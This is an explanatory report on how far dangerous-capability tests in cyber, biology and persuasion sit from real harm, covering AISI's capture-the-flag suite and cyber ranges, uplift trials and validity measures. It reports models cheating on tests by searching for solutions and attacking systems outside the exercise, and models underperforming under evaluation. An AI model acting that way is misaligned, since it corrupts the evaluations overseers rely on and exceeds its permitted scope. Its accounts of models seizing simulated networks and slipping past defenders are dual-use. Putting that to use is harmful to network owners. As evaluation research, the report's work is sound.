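# How far dangerous-capability tests sit from real-world harm in cyber, biology and persuasion

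## What capability tests measure and what harm would require

Dangerous-capability tests show whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm. AI companies run them before they release a model, and so do a few government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Three domains get much of the attention: cyber (breaking into computer systems), biology (the knowledge and laboratory skill needed to make a weapon) and persuasion (changing what people believe or do). Testers watch a model break into a machine they set up for the purpose, answer questions about laboratory work, or talk politics with volunteers. They don't observe the harm itself, but infer something about attacks on companies, epidemics and elections from the results. The gap between what they test and real-world harm is large in all three domains, though its size varies.

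This report distinguishes the standard evidence in a domain from operational harm. The standard evidence is the kind of test people usually rely on to judge danger in that domain. Operational harm is damage to real people, systems or institutions.

### What the tests look like

The basic cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on 40 such tasks from four hacking competitions. Its agent is a program that runs each command the model proposes on a Linux machine and returns the output, until the model submits an answer or runs out of turns. In one task, the target is a website whose login page asks for a password and a one-time code. The model gets a copy of the site's files. One file contains the username and password,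 and another checks the code so loosely that a value of the wrong type passes. A solver who spots both mistakes can log in and read the flag. The score is 1 for the right string and 0 otherwise. Each task's difficulty is rated by the time the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

A flag task usually demonstrates one skill. Intrusions into companies chain dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model can attempt a whole attack. One of them, described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, imitates a corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that AISI began building ranges because flag tasks mostly run on Linux servers in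 flat networks, where every machine can connect to every other, with few false trails and hardly any monitoring for the attacker to evade.

Biology tests use question sets and, much more rarely, trials in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological materials. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical troubleshooting. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its 2026 release has 279 questions, each with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only for an exact match. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI turned 108 questions from a third set, ProtocolQA, into short-answer form. Each question presents a commonly published laboratory procedure with a gross error added, describes the result, and asks how to fix it.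 An invented example is a recipe for copying DNA in which the step that separates the two strands runs at 60 °C instead of about 95 °C. The experimenter gets no copies, and the model has to explain why.

Wet-lab trials observe people doing physical laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, over 39 four-hour sessions. One of the five tasks was to keep a common line of human cells alive through three consecutive passages (moves to fresh dishes) with more than 85% of the cells living. All participants first had safety training and four hours of training in AI models, but no instruction in laboratory methods. The task description gave only the goal, so they had to find a method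 themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

Such a trial estimates uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have, usually the internet. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose expressing it as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without. If 6 people in 100 succeed without AI and 12 in 100 succeed with it, uplift is 2. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning in its own right because the model has enabled someone to do what they otherwise could not. SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped develop the virology test, ranks uplift studies as the highest form of evidence in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, but argues that question sets, which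 rank lower, still have a specific and important role.

The standard evidence on persuasion comes from randomized conversation experiments. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), researchers asked Americans about their political attitudes, had them discuss politics with a language model over five exchanges, and then repeated some of the questions. A control group did a writing task instead. The effect is the difference in attitude change between the groups. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but other studies instruct the model to argue for a set position. In automated versions, a second model plays the person. In one test from *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), the tested model spends five rounds trying to get a simulated person to eat less meat. The score is the change in that person's stated intention, on a scale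 from −6 to +6.

### Why testers use stand-ins

Researchers cannot ethically reproduce these harms to test a model. Vaccaro and colleagues cite ethical and security objections to having people build biological weapons, mount serious cyberattacks or design disinformation campaigns to see whether a model helps. Publishing a good test of weapon-making knowledge would also help people learn to make weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* therefore tests knowledge that leads to hazardous knowledge or is closely related to it, and excludes sensitive material. In persuasion research, simulated listeners let researchers test manipulation that would be wrong to practise on volunteers.

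Stand-ins are also quick. According to Ghanem, AISI often gets only a short window with an unreleased model. A computer can check a flag by comparing two strings, while a large trial with human subjects can take months to plan, run and analyse, by which time the developer may have a newer model. Even on quick tests, a score depends on elicitation, the effort put into prompts, tools and computing time to bring out what a model can do. On AISI's ranges, models kept getting further as the testers let them process more text, up to the limit of the budget, so a poor result may mean that the testers stopped too early.

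Test results affect decisions mainly through capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework, its published plan for managing severe risks, requires stronger safeguards. Developers often define the threshold by what a person could do with the model, but then test what the model can do alone. One framework graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets the biology threshold at enabling someone with only introductory experience to develop a biological weapon. Its preliminary check is accuracy on public question sets, including the biology part of WMDP. Because the check is so different from the threshold, a developer may not know whether a model has reached it. Anthropic, for instance, switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs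 actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025).

### From a score to damage

Five things have to be true before a test result turns into operational harm. Each is a link in a chain:

1. The model can do the task.
2. A person, or an AI agent, can put that ability to use.
3. It works under real conditions.
4. Someone attempts it.
5. Damage follows.

Most tests measure whether the model can do the task, but the other steps toward harm present different obstacles in each domain. To use a model's biological knowledge, a novice has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and then do the work by hand. A hacking agent requires no physical work, so putting the ability to use is easier in cyber than in the other domains. In real conditions, however, an attacker also faces defenders. AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for actions that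 would set off alarms. For persuasion, the equivalent obstacle is indifference, because citizens, unlike volunteers in an experiment, have not agreed to read what the model writes. In every domain, someone must also want to cause harm, and even a successful attempt may have little effect if the intruder finds nothing of value or the changed opinion fades before election day.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares causing harm to climbing a ladder to reach a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and its height is unrelated to how severe the harm would be. The ladder is what the actor already has, such as money, expertise, materials or an audience, and AI can add missing rungs. The same model can therefore put a well-equipped laboratory within reach of a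 gate and leave a novice near the ground, so anyone who calls a model dangerous needs to specify the actor.

Risk analysts write the chain as a product. In the form that Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use for cyber and biology,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average damage per success. What AI adds is the product with AI minus the product without it. Take invented numbers: 1,000 attempts a year, a 2% chance of success and $100,000 of damage per success make $2 million. If AI doubles the chance of success for every attacker, the total rises to $4 million. If only one attacker in ten uses it, the total is $2.2 million. But if AI also makes attacks so cheap that attempts triple, and all attackers use it, harm reaches $12 million, six times the starting level,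 from a model whose measured uplift is 2.

When an attack needs several steps in a row, P is the product of each step's chance of success. Five steps with an 80% chance each all succeed about 33% of the time. If AI makes one of those steps certain, the total rises to 41%. But suppose one step had only a 5% chance and the other four 80% each, so that the whole attack works 2% of the time. If AI raises the hard step to 50%, the attack works about 20% of the time, a tenfold increase. How much an improvement on a test matters therefore depends on whether the test covers the step that most limited attackers, which readers cannot tell from the score alone.

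The table shows where each kind of standard evidence enters the product.

| Test | Result | Factor it informs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | flag found or not | P, for a single step | the other steps, defenders, N, h |
| Cyber range | steps completed in an attack | P, for many steps in a row | defenders, N, h |
| Biology question set | share of correct answers | P, indirectly, through knowledge | use by people, manual skill, N, h |
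| Wet-lab trial | share of novices who finish | P, for the laboratory stage | materials, later stages, N, h |
| Conversation experiment | shift in opinion or action | P, per person who takes part | whether people listen, N, h |

Every row helps estimate P, but none directly helps estimate N or h. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes increases in the success of attacks, the number of attacks, and the size of the victims that attackers can take on. Only the first is closely related to what the usual tests measure. Leaving out N matters most in persuasion, where it is the number of people reached. If a conversation wins over 2 participants in 100, the same result means 10 people for a campaign that reaches 500 and 100,000 for one that reaches 5 million. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025)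 similarly criticizes safety frameworks for setting thresholds for what models can do but not for the resulting risk.

### The validity gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey prepared by over 100 experts with nominees from more than 30 countries, concludes that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, a problem it calls the evaluation gap. Many benchmarks, which are standardised tests with fixed tasks, do not measure the ability they claim to. In a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in one medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Testers also cannot foresee every way in which a model might fail. The medical case concerns ordinary use, so it establishes that a gap is common but does not show how wide it is for hacking or virology.

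A validity gap is the difference between what we would predict from a test result and what would happen in the world. It has three properties that can vary separately: size, rank agreement and uncertainty.

The real-world discount is the fraction of a measured effect that remains under real conditions. If a model takes over 40 of 100 undefended test networks but only 8 of 100 similar networks with active defenders, the discount is 8/40, or 0.2. The fraction can exceed 1. If criminals spend more on elicitation than the testers did and take over 50 networks in 100, it is 1.25, and the test understated the danger. Bengio and colleagues mention experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than they could, which can also make a test understate the danger.

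Rank agreement is whether the models or methods that score higher in a test also do more at the next link. Suppose four models score 80, 60, 40 and 20 in a test and succeed in 16, 12, 8 and 4 real-world cases out of 100. The discount is 0.2 for every model and the order is the same, so anyone who knows the discount can correct for it. If the same models instead succeed in 8, 16, 4 and 12 cases, the average discount is still 0.2, but the test order no longer predicts the real-world order. The usual measure of rank agreement is Spearman's correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. It is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, where a threshold on the test score could stop the wrong models. A similar mismatch can occur even between tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked fifteen models with eight reliable persuasion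 tests and found an average correlation of 0.25.

Low agreement between test scores and real-world results needs careful interpretation, because random error alone can produce it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example from software products. Changes in test scores truly explain 60% of the variation in real results, but random error makes up 20% of the variation in measured test scores and half of the variation in measured results. An analyst who ignores this error will find that test scores explain only 24% of the variation in measured results (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6), and may discard a decent test.

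Uncertainty describes how well anyone knows the other two. Suppose tests in two domains each point to $100 million of extra damage a year, and a safeguard becomes necessary at $10 million. The best estimate of the discount is 0.2 in both domains, so the best estimate of the damage is $20 million. In the first domain, the discount lies between 0.15 and 0.25, so the damage is between $15 million and $25 million and the safeguard is necessary. In the second, the discount lies anywhere between 0.01 and 1, so the damage could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million and the safeguard may or may not be necessary.

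*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI the terms psychologists developed for judging tests. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it names. A multiple-choice exam that a model can pass by spotting telltale wording lacks it. External validity is whether a result holds in other settings, such as a network with defenders. Criterion validity is whether scores correlate with an accepted standard, ideally a real outcome. Construct validity is generally poor. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found patterns in what the benchmarks measure and how they score it that undermine the conclusions people draw.

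Medicine has a similar problem. Survival takes years to observe, so some trials use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory marker that stands in for survival. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes this practice to cost and warns that the marker may be merely correlated with survival. For example, patients with a low level of some substance in the blood may live longer, but a drug that lowers that level may still shorten lives because it does damage by another route. Flag tasks carry the same risk. Good human hackers probably solve more of them than bad ones, but a developer who trains a model on thousands of similar puzzles may raise its score much more than its ability to steal from a bank.

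Schultzberg argues that trusting a surrogate requires a collection of past cases that record changes in both the surrogate and the outcome. One case is not enough, because it can't distinguish a stable relationship from the peculiarities of that case. He also notes that a company that ships or drops changes on test results alone stops collecting the outcomes that would show whether the test still works. Safety thresholds have the same problem, because when a high score leads a developer to lock a model down, nobody learns what an unprotected release would have done. His remedy is to run a full experiment on a random share of changes regardless of their test results, but there is no good equivalent for dangerous models.

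### Where a real outcome exists to check against

Of the three domains, cyber has the most data on real-world harm. Attacks happen constantly, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in theirs. But the records are rough. Anterola and colleagues compare the $16.6 billion of losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, in 859,532 complaints, with an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, which has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It is also hard to tell which losses AI caused, and Murray and colleagues found little data on harm directly linked to the use of AI systems. Researchers can therefore check test results against records of attacks in general, but they have much weaker evidence on the harm that AI contributes, which is what a test of an AI model ought to predict.

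Researchers have run some field experiments on persuasion, measuring what people believe or do in ordinary life after a campaign has tried to reach them. They can use the results to check the size of an effect found in a conversation experiment. The results are less useful for checking rank agreement, because that would require testing many models in the field at once, and Dementaviciute and colleagues note that persuasiveness has no gold standard. Whether a changed vote or donation is a harm also depends on who did the persuading and how honestly they did it.

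There is no known AI-enabled biological attack to check capability tests against. Murray and colleagues correctly observe that the absence of attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. If attacks occur at random at a constant rate, then with 95% confidence, ten years without one rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year (one every three and a third years). A far lower rate would still be alarming for an event that could kill a great many people. Would-be attackers also had no capable model to consult for most of any such ten-year period.

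## Cyber tests: capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks

Of the three domains, cyber has the best records of real harm and the most developed tests. AISI tests many of the same models on both capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges (simulated networks), so its results show how much of a model's success on single tasks carries over to a whole attack. Early in 2026 much of it did not, but the gap has narrowed quickly since.

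### How AISI builds and scores the tests

AISI's capture-the-flag suite has 96 tasks, each a self-contained system with a weakness to find and a defined route to the flag. Ghanem says that AISI commissioned custom tasks before it began adapting public ones. The advantage of custom tasks is that nobody has posted their solutions online. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 tasks that AISI reuses to compare models over time. Of these, 18 require a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten.

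A model typically gets five attempts at each task, and its score is the share of attempts in which it finds the flag. Each attempt has a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones, and has allowed up to 50 million on the two harder levels.

The corporate range, which AISI calls The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). Experts arranged its weaknesses into a chain of 32 steps, which starts with the attacker already having access to the network. AISI usually runs a recent model ten times, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run, and reports the average number of steps and the number of runs that end in a full takeover. AISI now estimates that the range takes 20 hours of expert work, but the abstract of its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress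 on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gives 14 hours, so these estimates of human time are rough.

### Results up to December 2026

In 2023, models solved fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice tasks. By 2025 they solved about half, and one became the first to complete an expert task, according to a press release from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

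AISI also summarizes a model's results on the suite as a single number, the time horizon. It assigns each task a length, which is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI measured this time for over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate it for the rest. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes, with 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came out well above the faster trend.

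The suite has too few long tasks to measure how far the models' time horizons extend. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Even with the low token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

Testers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. Public tests have this problem too. According to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported 93% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for the model of that name on another test, ExploitBench. But *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, cites a score of only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench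 that uses vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Either the model knew the older vulnerabilities from its training data or the newer ones are harder, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

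Models took a little longer to beat the simulated networks. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps of The Last Ones and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 reached 16. In April 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview, which solved 73% of expert-level tasks and became the first model to take over the whole network. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps.

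Mythos Preview failed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Earlier models had averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of its seven steps. Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT section, so its failure is weak evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment. A later checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and both came close to finishing it on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

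AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, including automated protection software on the machines, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

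Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly finished The Last Ones, never succeeded. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. If test designers misjudge the next few months by this much, it is hard to see how a developer could plan its safeguards around a forecast of test scores.

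### From single tasks to a chained attack

In the April results, Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks and 30% on the range, but the two scores are hard to compare directly because the range has 32 steps. If each step were as hard as an expert task, and success at one step were independent of success at the others, a model with a 73% chance at each would finish the range about once in 24,000 runs. To finish three times in ten, it would need about a 96% chance at each step. So either most steps must be much easier for the model than an expert task, or it must be able to recover from mistakes and try again, and probably both are true. Multiplying capture-the-flag scores together is therefore not a sound way to estimate the chance of a whole intrusion.

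Mythos Preview's average over ten runs includes three complete runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven runs stopped after about 18 steps on average, a little over halfway. AISI says it cannot tell from the record of a run whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep up a long plan. The difference matters for forecasting. If a skill is missing, the next model may have it and be able to go on to the later steps, whereas better planning would raise the chance of success at every step.

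The comparison is cleaner for GPT-5.5, which was nearly perfect on tasks that take an expert at least eight hours but took over The Last Ones, a simulated network, in only 3 of 10 runs, with up to forty times as many tokens. The time a task takes an expert evidently does not capture what makes a network hard.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives figures for two model generations. Irregular tests models for AI developers and worked with OpenAI on this evaluation.

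| Type of test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and using vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Setting evasion aside for the moment, Sol's success rate on the multi-stage scenarios was about 0.3 times its rate on single tasks, and Astra's was about 0.6 times. A tester who had worked out the discount on Sol and applied it to Astra would have predicted around 30% and been wrong by half. The single tasks also made the two models look like near equals, when one was twice as good at carrying an attack through. (On a third suite, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol 34.)

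The best evidence on whether the two kinds of test rank models alike comes from AISI's work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. On single tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as the older Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell below Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the best hacking models of its time. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and the two Opus models is about 0.7, if models that perform alike count as ties.

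The two rankings agree fairly well, although four models are very few. No two models swap order, but two pairs that tie on the single tasks separate on the range, with the open-weight model behind in both. GLM-5.2 trails the frontier by four months on the single tasks and by nearly seven on the range. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks, and it did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models.

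Small numbers of runs make the order even less certain. The later Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded on The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but if both models had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least that wide would still appear about a quarter of the time. The tests rank models that are far apart in the same order, but they can't reliably rank close ones. If a capability threshold falls between two close models, the developer's choice of test could therefore determine which one is restricted.

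### What the ranges leave out

In AISI's first ranges, the model starts with access to the network. A real attacker has to get in first, which may be the harder part. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark, tests the two stages separately. In the first, an agent attacks web applications exposed to the outside, and in the second, it starts with a foothold and tries to spread. The benchmark has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, and eight ranges with 156 internal machines. *AgentCyberRange* reports that GPT-5.5 did best of six systems, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks after a foothold. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%.

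The low figure for getting in is only partly reassuring. *AgentCyberRange* scores agents on how many vulnerabilities they can exploit, out of about seven per application, but an intruder needs only one. The main score also excludes some previously unknown vulnerabilities that the agents found in popular projects. And the benchmark does not cover phishing or other ways of tricking employees into giving access.

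AISI's two original ranges also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A noisy attacker would therefore score the same as a quiet one on The Last Ones, but would do much worse in a company with a competent security team. If, for illustration, each step of a 32-step attack had a 5% chance of triggering a response that ended it, an attacker who made no technical mistakes would still succeed only 19% of the time. Irregular's results suggest that a model can get much better at long attacks without getting noticeably better at hiding. Between Sol and Astra, success on multi-stage scenarios doubled, while evasion rose only from 51% to 52%.

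Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had Opus 4.6 attack simulated networks for 60 minutes, first with no opposition and then against defending AI agents that could monitor the machines and change their settings. They tried a defender on a single machine, one on every machine, and one with central control over the whole network.

| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
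| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One machine defended | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| Every machine defended, or central control | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The paper's main claim is that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, but this range omits the cases with one defended machine, where the attacker still captured 60 to 70% of the flags. In the smaller network, the attacker bypassed the defended machine and exploited an identical weakness in the machine next to it.

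The scores of zero also need careful interpretation. In the 30-machine network, the defenders won by closing the firewalls so tightly that nobody could reach any server. A company that did this would also lock out its own customers and staff, but the scoring counted only flags. The defenders also had administrative passwords for every machine.

In two more realistic exercises from a commercial provider, whose staff co-wrote the paper, the defenders got a 30-minute head start. In one, the number of machines the attacker took over fell from 16 to none. In the other, a defender running on Opus 4.6 cut the number by 45%, while a smaller model made such serious mistakes that the attacker took over 11 of 13, as many as with no defence. In this one study, active defence reduced the attacker's success by anywhere from 0 to about 100%, depending on how much of the network the defender covered and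 how competent it was, and that spread is too wide to use for adjusting cyber-range scores to real-world conditions.

Zero Energy closes only some of these gaps. It ran automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to what the software detected. Help Net Security lists other differences from a real company's network: the testers had switched off a built-in Windows protection because it clashed with the simulation, the security updates dated from before September 2026, and the network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. A configuration error also let the models skip the outward-facing machines and reach protected internal services directly, although they still had no passwords.

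Some of these simplifications may have made the range harder than real life. Attackers often get in through old, forgotten equipment, and Zero Energy had none. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's design, said it may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Many organizations do not have such a team. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

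How far the result counts towards a capability threshold depends on what "hardened" means. OpenAI places a model at its highest cyber level, Critical, if the model can devise and carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets" given only a high-level goal (a separate condition concerns finding new vulnerabilities). The Astra models used techniques of their own to break into Zero Energy, which AISI calls a hardened network, but the range had no one on duty, so only its configuration was hardened. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

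### When a test makes a model look safe

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives the starkest case of weak elicitation. Meta ran cyber tests on one of its models and concluded that it lacked dangerous capabilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model still turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests had given no good reason to draw that conclusion.

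Mistakes of this kind are often simple ones that a criminal would fix. For example, testers leave out a tool the model needs, let it stop too early, or mark a correct answer wrong because of its format.

Testers may also count only one attempt. A model that succeeds on 20% of single tries has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. By the same calculation, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, would have about an 83% chance of taking over The Last Ones at least once in five tries. The number of tries a real attacker gets depends on the defenders, who may prevent further attempts after one failure on a network they are watching.

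Token budgets matter at least as much. On The Last Ones, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. A 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run the weaker model about 70 times for the price of one run of the stronger. AISI's scores compare the models at equal numbers of tokens, so they do not show which model does more damage per dollar.

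Scores can also be too high, because the automatic check of a flag does not verify how the model obtained it. AISI found that all five models it examined cheated in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the exercise. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and AISI regards them as lower bounds. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues caught a team of agents looking up published solutions to a commercial training network. The team had collected 19 of the 27 flags, but only 14 were legitimate.

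AISI thinks the understatement is larger for Zero Energy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But the configuration error gave the models a head start, and the results are a floor only for an attacker who is already inside the network. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

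## Cyber attacks outside the test environment

AISI's first ranges had no defenders. Researchers can't tell from a range score how much that matters, but they can learn it from real break-ins, which provide a criterion, a real outcome to check a test against. In an authorised test, the owner of a live network lets people and AI agents attack it. Researchers know who tried and what each found, but the attackers hold back and the defenders cooperate. In 2026, models that developers were testing also broke into real companies by accident. The companies had no warning, which makes these cases realistic, but nobody knows how many similar attempts failed. Only criminal and state attacks include every step from motive to damage, and investigators learn only about the ones they catch.

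### Professionals and agents on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with ten security professionals on a large university's computer science network. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, five of which could be reached only through the university's private connection. The professionals received $2,000 each and had up to ten hours of active work to find weaknesses and show that they could exploit them. Each finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity.

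The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to sub-agents and a separate module checks findings before submission. They ran two versions and counted the first ten hours of each. The better one combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Nine of its 11 findings were valid, and it ranked second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The other version, which used only OpenAI's GPT-5, also submitted 11 findings, but only six were valid, and it ranked above five professionals. All ten professionals found at least one critical weakness that gave them control of a system.

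Lin and colleagues also report scores on Cybench's flag tasks for three of the agents on the live network, which allows a small check of whether the agents rank in the same order on both.

| Agent and model | Cybench | Valid findings, live network | Points, live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 6 | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 4 | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 4 | 23.6 |

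The Spearman correlation between Cybench scores and points on the live network is 0.5, but with three agents and one live run each, this is hardly evidence of anything. The first two rows are more useful because both agents use the same model. Lin and colleagues attribute the small difference in their Cybench scores to chance, but on the live network ARTEMIS earned 2.7 times as many points as CyAgent, a simpler agent. ARTEMIS adds no hacking knowledge, but it keeps notes, divides up the work and can carry on for hours, which a short flag task hardly requires. A tester who compared the two agents only on flag tasks would have concluded that these features were worthless.

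The agents missed weaknesses mostly for reasons other than a lack of hacking skill. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a remote-control page in a web browser, but ARTEMIS works through text commands and struggled with the page. Both versions of ARTEMIS did get into an old server that the professionals gave up on when modern browsers refused to load its page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its difficulty was noticing them.

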